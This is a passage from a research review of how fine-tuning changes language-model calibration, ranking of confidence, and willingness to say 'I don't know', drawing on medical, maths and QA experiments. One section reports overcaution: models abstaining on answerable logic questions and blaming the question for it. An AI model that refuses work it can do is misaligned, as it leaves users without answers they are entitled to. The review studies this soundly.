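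The two WinoGrande rows show the same pattern. They share a test set, in which the model chooses the word that fits a sentence, but one uses nearly four times as much training data. The additional data cut ECE from 20.5 to 14.8 points. The implied confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.3%, so all of the improvement in ECE came from better accuracy.

When a model is nearly certain of every answer, its calibration on new material depends on its accuracy there. Wang and colleagues tested the model tuned on OpenBookQA on other subjects. ECE was 13.5 points on an easier set of science questions, between 17.6 and 19.2 on business, culture and history questions from MMLU, and 23.4 on psychology. Accuracy fell from 84.8% on OpenBookQA to 73.5% on psychology. The implied confidence was between 96% and 98% on all of these tests and slightly higher on psychology than on OpenBookQA, so users could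 not have told from the model's confidence that the questions were outside the subject it was tuned on.

Fine-tuning on medicine had a similar but milder effect. After training on 10,000 of the rewritten MedMCQA questions, the model had an ECE of 16.5 points on multiple-choice health questions and 22.6 on law. Its implied confidence was only 76% on health and 71% on law, perhaps because it had been trained to write out answers but was tested on picking an option. The 5-point drop in confidence from health to law was too small to match the 11-point drop in accuracy.

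The results were similar for the other models Wang and colleagues tuned on the five tasks. ECE ranged from 8.5 to 19.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.6 to 26.0 for Llama2-13B, and from 10.2 to 25.9 for Mistral-7B.

These tables contain no ECE for the starting models. They show that the models were badly miscalibrated after fine-tuning, and the experiment with mixtures shows that the choice of data affects how badly, but neither shows how much fine-tuning changed calibration. If Llama3-8B's chat version was already overconfident, fine-tuning may have added little to the miscalibration, and may even have lowered ECE by improving accuracy.

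### A before figure from chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, measured the starting model, MedGemma-4B-IT, a medical chat model from Google that accepts images. They asked it yes-or-no questions about what a chest X-ray shows and computed its confidence by applying the softmax function to only the first-token logits for "Yes" and "No".

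They compared this starting model with two LoRA versions, one adapting all 34 layers of the language model and the other only five middle layers. They trained the five-layer version on 2,000 questions about images from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They tested all three models on 196 other questions from that collection and on 861 questions from PadChest, a collection from another site that the models had not trained on.

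On the unfamiliar PadChest images, the all-layer version's accuracy was 66.2%, down from 78.7% for the starting model, and its ECE was 26.9 points, up from 15.9. If the miscalibration was all overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 95% to about 93%, while accuracy fell by more than 12 points. On the familiar images, accuracy barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.2%, and ECE fell from 14.5 points to 12.9, a difference that could easily be chance with only 196 questions.

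The damage to ranking was worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured it by having each model answer the questions it was most confident about first, and averaging its error rate as it answered more. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, this average equals its overall error rate. On the unfamiliar images, the starting model averaged 5.7%, far below its overall error rate of 21.3%. The all-layer version averaged 36.2%, slightly above its overall 33.8%, so its confidence ranked its answers no better than chance. On the familiar images, the same version ranked its answers better than the starting model did, averaging 6.5% against 11.3%. A developer who tested only on the familiar images would have concluded that fine-tuning had improved the model's confidence.

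The five-layer version did much better on the unfamiliar images, with 91.4% accuracy and an ECE of 11.1 points. Its accuracy and ECE add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for a purely overconfident model, so it must have been underconfident on some answers. The better calibration may not come from adapting fewer layers, because Sadanandan and Behzadan trained this version with a loss that also rewards consistent answers to reworded questions. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, accuracy on the unfamiliar images ranged from 52% to 92%, so the reported model is close to the best of them.

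The starting model's figures are fragile too, because it changed its answer to 74% of the unfamiliar questions when Sadanandan and Behzadan reworded them. Its ECE of 15.9 points applies to one wording of the questions, and another might give a different baseline.

### How well confidence ranks written answers

The quality of translations and other long outputs is a matter of degree, so ECE does not apply directly. *Confident in a Confidence Score* instead used the prediction-rejection ratio, which discards outputs one at a time, least confident first, and tracks the average quality of the rest. A score of 1 means that ranking outputs by confidence works as well as ranking them by true quality, 0 means it works no better than random ranking, and a negative score means it works worse than random.

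The study's 216 configurations combined six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen2.5-14B, with twelve confidence measures and three tasks: translating English to Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). The ratio fell in 112 configurations and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant.

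We probably can't learn much about fine-tuning from that near-even split. Some of the twelve measures express confidence, such as the average token probability. Others express uncertainty, such as the average token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. An uncertainty measure has to be reversed before it can serve as confidence, and the published values suggest that this step was skipped. For Llama 3.1-8B on SQuAD, the ratio rose by 0.081 for token probability and fell by 0.077 for token entropy. The two changes are nearly equal and opposite in all 18 pairs of model and task. If the step was skipped, a single improvement would count once as a gain and once as a loss, and the total would be roughly even whatever fine-tuning did.

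The results are clearer for token probability alone, which ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 pairs and worse in five, four of which were maths. This is evidence that fine-tuning on a task often makes token probabilities a better guide to which outputs are good, at least on test questions that resemble the training data. Some of the gain may be trivial, because an untuned model often doesn't attempt the task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* therefore repeated the comparison with the model after one pass through the data as the starting point. Only two of the resulting declines were statistically significant, so most of the measurable change happened in the first pass or came from using the untuned model as an unsuitable baseline.

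Ranking can improve even as overconfidence rises. Over the later training passes, token probabilities tended to increase on most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. On 51% of SQuAD test questions, Llama 3.1-8B became more confident while its answer got worse, and on 12% it became less confident while its answer improved. The pattern was weaker for most other models, and Flan-T5 showed a strong opposite pattern on translation. Measures based on agreement between repeated outputs tended towards underconfidence. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, although this resemblance does not guarantee a right answer.

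*Confident in a Confidence Score* also gives an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Before fine-tuning, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. On this set, the AUROC of token probability for identifying correct answers rose in four of the six models and fell in two. It fell most for Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.69 to 0.55.

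### Supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers increasingly use other training methods after supervised fine-tuning or instead of it, and these affect confidence differently. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of maths problems. They trained the supervised copy on worked solutions from a larger model, keeping only those with correct final answers. The reinforcement learning copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The third copy, trained by on-policy distillation, also wrote its own solutions, but the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token.

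They measured confidence from the $k$ most probable next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log p(v).$$

The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens' probabilities are then very small and their negative logarithms are large. With $k = 2$, for example, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99% to 1% split gives 2.31.

They used this score to predict, before the model began its reasoning, whether its most common answer over many attempts would be correct. The starting model's AUROC, averaged over four test sets, was 0.594, which is already poor. It was 0.526 after supervised tuning, 0.320 after reinforcement learning and 0.644 after distillation. Two of the four sets are competition papers with only 30 problems each, so the results on MATH500, which has 500 problems, are more reliable. On MATH500, AUROC fell slightly after supervised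 tuning, from 0.613 to 0.580. After reinforcement learning it was 0.255, so the model's confidence still carried information but tended to be higher on problems it got wrong. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745. Since the score at this stage depends only on the first token, it may reflect how fixed the model's opening words had become more than any judgement about the problem.

The methods ranked differently once the reasoning was complete. Li, Du and colleagues compared a majority vote over all of a model's solutions with a vote over only the most confident tenth. Using the smaller vote barely changed the starting model's average accuracy, which went from 46.2% to 46.4%. It raised the reinforcement learning copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised copy's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled copy's from 58.5% to 53.5%. A vote with a tenth as many solutions tends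 to be less accurate anyway, so these falls don't prove that the confidence scores were useless. On one competition exam, though, the distilled copy became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones in the later part of the reasoning.

After supervised tuning, confidence was still useful during the reasoning. Stopping the supervised copy's least confident solutions early raised accuracy on one competition exam from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. The effect of fine-tuning on confidence in a long answer therefore depends on when confidence is measured. All of these results measure how well confidence ranks answers, so they don't show whether any copy became overconfident.

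*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared how supervised tuning, more reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation affected calibration when applied to identical data. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose final training stage had been reinforcement learning. The results favoured supervised tuning, which restored well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by making the model more accurate.

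The theory predicts this result for an overconfident starting model trained with cross-entropy, but the recipe was not typical domain fine-tuning. The training data covered all seven benchmark tasks, included versions in which the model evaluates its own answers, and used labels the model had generated. Training on the original GSM8K answers instead lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas self-generated labels raised it to 94.6%. A hospital tuning a model on its own records would not have these advantages, and the result does not cover questions from outside the training tasks.

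### Does LoRA spare calibration?

In one comparison, LoRA led to a lower ECE than full fine-tuning, almost entirely because accuracy was higher. LoRA might also be expected to do less harm because it changes fewer parameters, but average confidence was nearly the same with both methods. After training Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5 points with LoRA and 29.8 with full fine-tuning, and accuracy of 81.4% and 66.8%. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives an average confidence of about 98% and 97%. The two runs also used different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, so full fine-tuning may simply have had worse settings.

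An experiment on RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, appears to show the opposite. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. ECE was 1.8 points with full fine-tuning, but 14.9 and 15.2 points with two sizes of LoRA.

The first of these figures, an ECE of 1.8 points, can't describe new questions. The fully tuned model had an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 66.7% on held-out examples. If both applied to the same examples, ECE would be at least 29 points. The 1.8 points must come from examples on which the model was nearly always right, presumably those it had trained on. A fully tuned model can have 96% confidence and 96% accuracy on such examples because it has memorised them. The theory predicts that a model that has done this will be overconfident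 on other examples.

If Steele's models were as confident on the held-out examples, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 29 points for full fine-tuning and 19 to 22 for LoRA, which would reverse the result. Their confidence there was probably lower, so these figures are only rough. Steele also ran the calibration analysis with a single seed and used one learning rate for every method, which left the LoRA models less accurate than the fully tuned one.

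*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, using several seeds and tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. Neither method was consistently better calibrated. LoRA had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on judging grammar (12.0 points against 13.6), matching questions to passages (3.6 against 7.2) and spotting paraphrases (8.8 against 11.1). Full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on sentiment (3.5 against 4.6) and on a small set of inference questions (10.4 against 12.4). Only the difference on matching questions to passages is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

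Neither RoBERTa experiment can show a change from before tuning, because researchers normally add a new, untrained output layer to such a model for each task, and the model's answer probabilities are not meaningful until they tune it. The same applies to *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which found that fine-tuned BERT models could be severely miscalibrated. The paper established early on that tuned models can be overconfident, but it does not show how domain training affects a chat model that already answers questions.

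LoRA therefore does not reliably prevent loss of calibration. The all-layer version in Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-ray experiment used LoRA and had the largest measured loss of calibration. Where LoRA does help, it is probably because the model stays more accurate on unfamiliar questions, which keeps its accuracy closer to a confidence that is high with or without LoRA.

### Comparisons with the starting model

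Each experiment below tested a model before and after further training. All the figures for a specialised domain come from one medical model with 4 billion parameters. None of the experiments followed one model from its base version through chat training and then domain training, so they can't show how much of a domain model's overconfidence comes from each kind of training. The Mistral-7B row, from Nakkiran and colleagues, covers only the step from base to chat model.

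| Study | Starting model | Further training | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B-IT | LoRA, all layers | Unfamiliar X-rays | ECE 15.9 to 26.9 points (+11.0) |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B-IT | LoRA, all layers | Familiar X-rays | ECE 14.5 to 12.9 points (−1.6) |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B-IT | LoRA, five layers, special loss | Unfamiliar X-rays | ECE 15.9 to 11.1 points (−4.8) |
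| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B-IT | LoRA, five layers, special loss | Familiar X-rays | ECE 14.5 to 10.9 points (−3.6) |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Supervised, self-generated labels | The tasks it trained on | Calibration improved |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B base | Instruction tuning, then preference optimisation | General questions and maths | Calibration worse after the preference stage |
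| Li, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised | Maths, before reasoning | AUROC 0.594 to 0.526; no ECE |
| Li, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | Maths, before reasoning | AUROC 0.594 to 0.320; no ECE |
| Li, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | On-policy distillation | Maths, before reasoning | AUROC 0.594 to 0.644; no ECE |
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Six models | Supervised | Translation, reading questions, maths | Ranking by token probability better in 13 of 18 pairs, worse in 5; no ECE |

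## Before-and-after experiments on saying "I don't know"

To test whether a fine-tuned model still declines questions it cannot answer, researchers have to ask it such questions and count how often it abstains, ideally both before and after tuning, because its token probabilities don't show this. Shen et al. and Shi et al. ran this test on open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both groups published much more about the models after tuning than before it, so it helps to know first how often a chat model usually abstains and how much of that abstention is worth keeping.

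### How much the starting model abstains

Chat models abstain more than base models because developers train them to, but not every later stage of training increases abstention. *AbstentionBench* tested Tülu, an open family of chat models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined tended to rise through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. It then fell after the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check. That stage resembles domain tuning because the material is narrow and every task has a definite right answer. A model that has already gone through it may have less abstention left to lose in domain tuning.

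Some of a chat model's abstentions are also mistakes. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* calls this "abstention inflation" and demonstrates it with 1,000 logic questions, in which the model has to label a conclusion true or false based on given statements. Every question has a definite answer. When the study added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The option's wording had little effect, since replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's explanation for choosing "Cerulean" described it as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

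To see how many of these abstentions were needless, the study repeated the same questions without the third option. The models got 66.1% of them right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share $a$ of the questions and guesses the rest, then

$$0.661 = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a),$$

which gives $a = 0.32$. By this estimate, about a third of the abstentions were on questions that the models could answer, and the other two thirds may have reflected real uncertainty. The models were no help in telling the two apart. Given a choice between blaming their own inability and blaming the question, they blamed the question at least 94.6% of the time.

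The study's "clearest single case" against genuine uncertainty is GPT-5.4-nano on the harder of the two logic sets, where it abstained on 69.4% of questions. The other results for this case support genuine uncertainty, because the model mostly declined questions it could not do. When it had to answer everything, it got only 52.5% of those questions right, which is no better than guessing, and 61.9% of the whole set. When it could abstain, it was right on about 76% of the questions it answered.

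All three models also abstained much more often when abstaining was correct. On 600 further questions whose correct label was "Unknown", they chose that label 85.1% of the time, so the refusal gap was about 51 points.

Instruction tuning seems to be the main source of the needless abstentions. In the two smallest Gemma models, it added 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points of needless abstention for each point of accuracy it added on the harder logic set. This tradeoff largely disappeared in the bigger models. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, offering the third option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" by 11.7 in the version with supervised instruction tuning, by 5.4 in the base model, and by only 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

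Most domain fine-tuning experiments start from small chat models, which are the most likely to abstain needlessly. If such a model abstains less after tuning, part of the change may be an improvement. However, needless abstention depends heavily on the question format. On four-option questions, including some from a medical licensing exam, the commercial models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. A drop in needless abstention also can't explain why a model abstains less on questions about things that don't exist, because abstaining is always right on those questions.

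### Tuning on invented contracts, invented authors and recent news

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets of facts that neither model could have known. PISTOL has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 invented business contracts, and TOFU has 20 about each of 200 invented authors. For the third dataset, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikinews reports published between January and June 2025, after both models' training data ended.

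Before tuning, the Llama model declined to answer questions about such news, as it did with the one about Kevin Farrell. Shen and colleagues trained each model until it reproduced the training answers almost word for word. Every full fine-tuning and LoRA run scored at least 0.995 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. They then asked the tuned models the 187 questions about fictitious things, such as the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq".

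Both of their scoring methods could miss a valid abstention. Phrase matching looked only for the phrases the starting models usually used to abstain, and the 20 human judges could reject a bare "I don't know" because it did not refer to the question. The LoRA columns below give the phrase-matching score, then the human score. The full fine-tuning scores were the same under both methods.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama3-8B, full | Llama3-8B, LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B, full | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA |
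|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented contracts (PISTOL) | 400 | 0% | 0.5% / 0% | 0% | 0.5% / 4.7% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | 4,000 | 0% | 21.5% / 12.7% | 0% | 23.6% / 15.2% |
| News from 2025 | not stated | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% | 3.1% / 5.8% |

Full fine-tuning removed abstention in all six cases. LoRA preserved a little of it, mainly after training on the invented authors. The results of the two scoring methods differ most there. For Llama, about 40 of the 187 replies contained a stock phrase for not knowing, but the judges accepted only about 24 as real admissions of ignorance. For Qwen on contracts, phrase matching found one abstention, while human judges found about nine. By either method, the LoRA models failed to abstain on at least three quarters of the questions.

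Shen and colleagues checked that both starting models could abstain on these questions, but they don't report how often the models did so. If the rate was close to 100%, tuning lowered it by 85 to 100 percentage points. Strict judging probably doesn't explain the zeros, because the same judges scored models tuned with a method designed to preserve abstention at 95% to 100%.

The LoRA models tuned on TOFU kept more of their abstention than those tuned on PISTOL, even though TOFU has ten times as many pairs. The form of the answers may explain this. TOFU's answers are full sentences, much like a chat model's usual replies, whereas answers about the contracts and the news can be as short as "10" or "Vladimir Putin". Training on very short answers could teach a model to start every reply with a name or a number instead of "I'm not aware". This is only a guess, because Shen and colleagues did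 not vary the form of the answers separately.

The 187 questions are also fairly easy to recognise as unanswerable, since many contain a word like "imaginary" or "mythical". In a harder test, Shen and colleagues tuned models on one invented dataset and asked them about the other, where the wording doesn't reveal that the content is fictional. The standard methods preserved even less abstention in this test.

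### Tuning on general-knowledge and medical questions

Shi and colleagues used more conventional training data. They tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and another on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They tested both versions on five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Three make up UnknownBench: FalseQA, the non-existent concepts and the altered search queries. The other two, Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ) and SelfAware, mix ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer, such as questions about unsolved scientific problems or the distant future.

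They report F1 and the refusal gap for each set. If half the questions in a set are unanswerable, these two numbers determine the abstention rates behind them. With $F$ for the F1 score, $g$ for the gap and $r$ for the abstention rate on unanswerable questions,

$$r = \frac{F\,(1 - g)}{2\,(1 - F)},$$

and the rate on answerable questions is $r - g$. For the non-existent concepts after HotpotQA tuning, this gives 0.355 × 0.862 / 1.291, or about 24% on unanswerable questions and 10% on answerable ones. Four of the five sets appear to be split roughly in half. SelfAware has a smaller share of unanswerable questions, so the formula does not apply to it.

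| Test set | F1, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | Implied abstention, unanswerable / answerable | F1, MedMCQA | Gap, MedMCQA | Implied abstention, unanswerable / answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5% | 23.3 | 50% / 26% | 58.5% | 28.6 | 50% / 22% |
| Non-existent concepts | 35.5% | 13.8 | 24% / 10% | 45.1% | 20.6 | 33% / 12% |
| Altered search queries | 32.4% | 17.1 | 20% / 3% | 52.4% | 29.6 | 39% / 9% |
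| KUQ | 68.5% | 50.1 | 54% / 4% | 67.5% | 48.1 | 54% / 6% |
| SelfAware | 67.0% | 51.1 | – | 62.7% | 45.9 | – |

On KUQ, the tuned models still abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions and rarely on the ordinary ones, a gap of around 50 points. The gap on SelfAware was similar. The tuned models did much worse on invented concepts and altered search queries. One plausible reason is that a question about the distant future looks unanswerable from its wording, but a question about an invented medicine looks like any other question about a medicine, so the model can decline it only by detecting that it has no information about that name.

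On FalseQA, both tuned models abstained on more than a fifth of the normal questions, so part of the narrow gap comes from too much abstention. Some of that excess may already have been present in the starting model.

The size of the loss is less clear. Shi and colleagues plot the model's honesty on FalseQA during HotpotQA training and describe the decline as substantial, but their results table for the five sets has no row for the starting model, so readers can't calculate the losses from the scores after tuning. For example, a 50-point gap on KUQ could be down from 80 or almost unchanged.

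The two versions can still be compared because they came from the same starting model, so any difference between their final scores equals the difference between their losses. On the altered search queries, HotpotQA training reduced the refusal gap by 12.5 points more than MedMCQA training did. On SelfAware, MedMCQA training reduced it by 5.3 points more. Neither dataset was more harmful on both tests, so the loss on one kind of unanswerable question poorly predicts the loss on another.

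Averaged over the three parts of UnknownBench, the gap was 18 points after HotpotQA training and 26 after MedMCQA training. As a rough comparison, Liu and colleagues measured gaps of 15 points for the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 36 for the chat version of Mistral-7B, both untuned general chat models from 2023. The tuned models fall between them, but those two are weak standards by now and older than the starting model used here.

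The tests also leave out real questions in the domain that the model cannot answer, which matter a great deal in practice. After MedMCQA training, the model got only 10.3% of the medical test questions right. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so it presumably had to write out its answers. The accuracy figure does not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so we can't tell from it whether the model declined most of the other 90%, which would make it safe but not very useful, or answered them all, which would make it dangerous.

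### Why the two results differ

Much of the contrast between abstention rates of 0 to 15% and refusal gaps of 50 points comes from the test questions. Shen and colleagues asked only about fictitious things. Shi and colleagues' closest test asked about non-existent concepts, and the implied abstention rates there are 24% and 33%. Their tuned models abstained more often than Shen and colleagues' LoRA models, but still answered at least two thirds of these questions.

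The training data probably explains most of the remaining difference. Shen and colleagues chose facts that the starting models could not know, so the models would have declined to answer nearly every training question. In theory, training on such questions reduces abstention the most. HotpotQA and MedMCQA ask about the real world, and an 8-billion-parameter model already knows some of the answers. Training on questions it can already answer barely affects how often it says "I don't know".

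Shen and colleagues also trained until the models could recite the answers, because they wanted to teach specific facts. By then a model assigns almost no probability to abstaining on the training questions, and any change that carries over to similar questions is near its maximum. The two groups used different starting models and different ways of counting, and neither varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

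Shi and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary domain tuning, in which a developer trains a model on many varied questions from a field so that it can answer new ones well. MedMCQA is a realistic example of such data, at least for medicine. Shen and colleagues' experiment is closer to a company training a model to recall its own records exactly, such as contracts, orders or product details. A customer-support model could fall into either group, depending on how much of its training data consists of facts about one company. Tuning on company records carries the greater risk, because customers will ask about orders and products that were not in the training data, and those questions look just like questions about the ones that were.

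### New facts, accuracy and calibration

Researchers had suspected for some years before either experiment that training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short factual questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?"

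They sorted the questions by testing the model with ten prompts for each, much as Wang and colleagues later did, and classed 36% as unknown because the model never answered them correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, and trained on each for 50 passes. They also recorded results when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

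The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known answers in its training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had memorised the whole training set, and the unknown questions had clearly reduced its accuracy.

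| Training questions | Test accuracy at the peak | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly with every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Answered correctly with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Never answered correctly (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Training only on unknown questions also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. On test questions it had answered correctly with every prompt before training, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

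Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula that they fitted to the results after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known questions that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown questions. Suppose that half of a training set is unknown. A model that has learned all the known answers and none of the unknown ones should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown answers too, its predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%, which more than cancels the earlier gain. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. On question types absent from the training data, both coefficients were less than half as large, at 3.2 and −3.0.

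Shen and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues when they introduce the loss of abstention, but the earlier work measured accuracy. It used PaLM 2-S, a base model that nobody had trained to abstain, and every test question had an answer. Gekhman and colleagues treated wrong answers as the sign of hallucination. Their results show that memorising new facts makes a model less accurate, but not whether it makes the model less likely to say "I don't know".

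These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that tuning on unknown questions gave better calibration than tuning on known ones. A model can be less accurate than another but better calibrated. Suppose a model tuned on known questions gets 43% of test questions right with an average confidence of 75%, while a copy tuned on unknown questions gets 37% right with an average confidence of 45%. The copy is less accurate by 6 percentage points, but it is overconfident by only 8 points, compared with 32 for the first model.

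The effect of training on unknown questions also depends on the kind of question. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with multiple-choice science questions, where practice on one question can help with another, and their model's accuracy on new questions rose as it trained on unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues used isolated facts. Learning where one town is does not help a model locate another, so their model had little to gain from the unknown questions.

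The length of training probably matters too. Unknown questions keep a model's confidence down while it is still getting them wrong, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment they did little harm to accuracy during that period. Once the model has memorised them, accuracy falls, and in theory they no longer keep confidence down. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure confidence, so this last effect is still a prediction. If it is right, a developer who stops training early can keep unknown questions in the data for calibration without losing much accuracy.

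Stopping fine-tuning early may help less with abstention, and it doesn't help a company that wants a model to recite its contracts, because the purpose of that training is to memorise facts that are new to the model.

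## Comparisons of released domain models with general models

Many organisations use a domain model that another team has released. The obvious check is to run it and a general model on the same questions. This comparison isolates the effect of domain training only if the two models were identical before that training, and few released models come in such pairs.

### UltraMedical and its general counterpart

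The closest medical pair is Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model of the same size and design. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) treats UltraMedical as a medical fine-tune of the Instruct model. Keng and Sun gave both models two tests built from sentences in patients' health records. In the definitions test, the model had to pick the right meaning of a medical term from five similar options. In the jargon test, it had to decide whether a layperson would probably fail to understand a term, and the right answer was "yes" for half the questions.

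The general model was more accurate on both tests, but only the difference on the jargon questions is too large to be chance. It scored 76.1% against the domain model's 74.1% on 1,495 definitions questions, and 58.8% against 53.1% on 2,990 jargon questions.

UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tests. When Keng and Sun grouped the answers by token-probability confidence, UltraMedical's accuracy fell short of its confidence in the high-confidence groups, while the general model's accuracy stayed closer to its confidence. They call the difference in calibration sharp, but they give no ECE values in the text, so its size can't be compared with the 11-point rise in the chest X-ray experiment.

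The two models gave different answers to 565 of the jargon questions. In 563 of these, UltraMedical labeled the term as jargon and the general model did not. UltraMedical was wrong in 367 of those cases and right in 196. Its extra errors therefore come almost entirely from labeling ordinary words such as "elevated" and "vaccination" as jargon when they appear in a medical record.

UltraMedical was also more confident in its wrong answers than the general model. Where only one model was wrong, the logits of the two possible answers differed by an average of 3.04 for UltraMedical's errors and 1.64 for the general model's. The softmax function converts differences of that size to confidence of about 95% and 84%. For "elevated", UltraMedical's confidence in the wrong answer comes to 99.7%. The general model also made some very confident errors, such as classifying surgical "dressings" as not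 jargon with about 98% confidence.

Some of UltraMedical's errors are debatable. The terms came from a dataset in which medical experts had marked words that a reader with a seventh-grade education would find hard. Keng and Sun then moved a term into the "not jargon" group if an automatic filter found its medical definition close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. Experts had therefore marked every term in that group as hard, and UltraMedical's 367 wrong answers agree with them. The filter makes sense for a word like "tablet", but part of the overconfidence measured on this test is disagreement with the filter.

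The definitions test gives better evidence because the two models were about equally accurate on it. UltraMedical's worse calibration on this test therefore probably comes from higher confidence.

Even so, this is not a controlled experiment. Keng and Sun did not train UltraMedical, and they name its training data and fine-tuning procedure as possible confounds. If UltraMedical's developers used preference optimisation, that stage could have caused the overconfidence regardless of the data's subject, as the Mistral-7B comparison suggests. Keng and Sun tried to train their own medical version to settle this, but the resulting models were too unreliable to use.

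The study checked whether the wording of the prompt explained the results. The general model was more accurate with every wording tested, although its lead on definitions shrank to 0.3 points without an instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The checks measured accuracy, not calibration.

### Medical models that read images

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of four models that accept images, using 1,179 closed-ended questions from three public sets of medical images. In one version of the test, they asked each model for an answer and a confidence score. In another, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and took the highest probability as the model's confidence.

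| Model | Specialised in medicine | ECE, one answer (points) | ECE, several guesses (points) | AUROC, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-Med-7B | Yes | 44.3 | 42.7 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | No | 32.7 | 32.8 | 0.56 |
| Molmo-7B | No | 27.7 | 39.7 | 0.52 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Yes | 25.6 | 19.6 | 0.50 |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-Med's 44.3 points with Molmo's 27.7 and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on domain data may impair calibration. But the two models come from different developers and also differ in design and other training data, so the 16.6-point gap combines the effect of medical training with the effects of these other differences.

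LLaVA-NeXT is a closer match because, like this version of LLaVA-Med, it uses a Mistral language model with 7 billion parameters. The gap between them is smaller, at 11.6 points, but it varies widely with the questions, from 21.8 points on one set of images to 8.7 on another and 4.3 on the third. LLaVA-NeXT is also an upgrade of the LLaVA-1.5 design, so some of its advantage may come from better general training.

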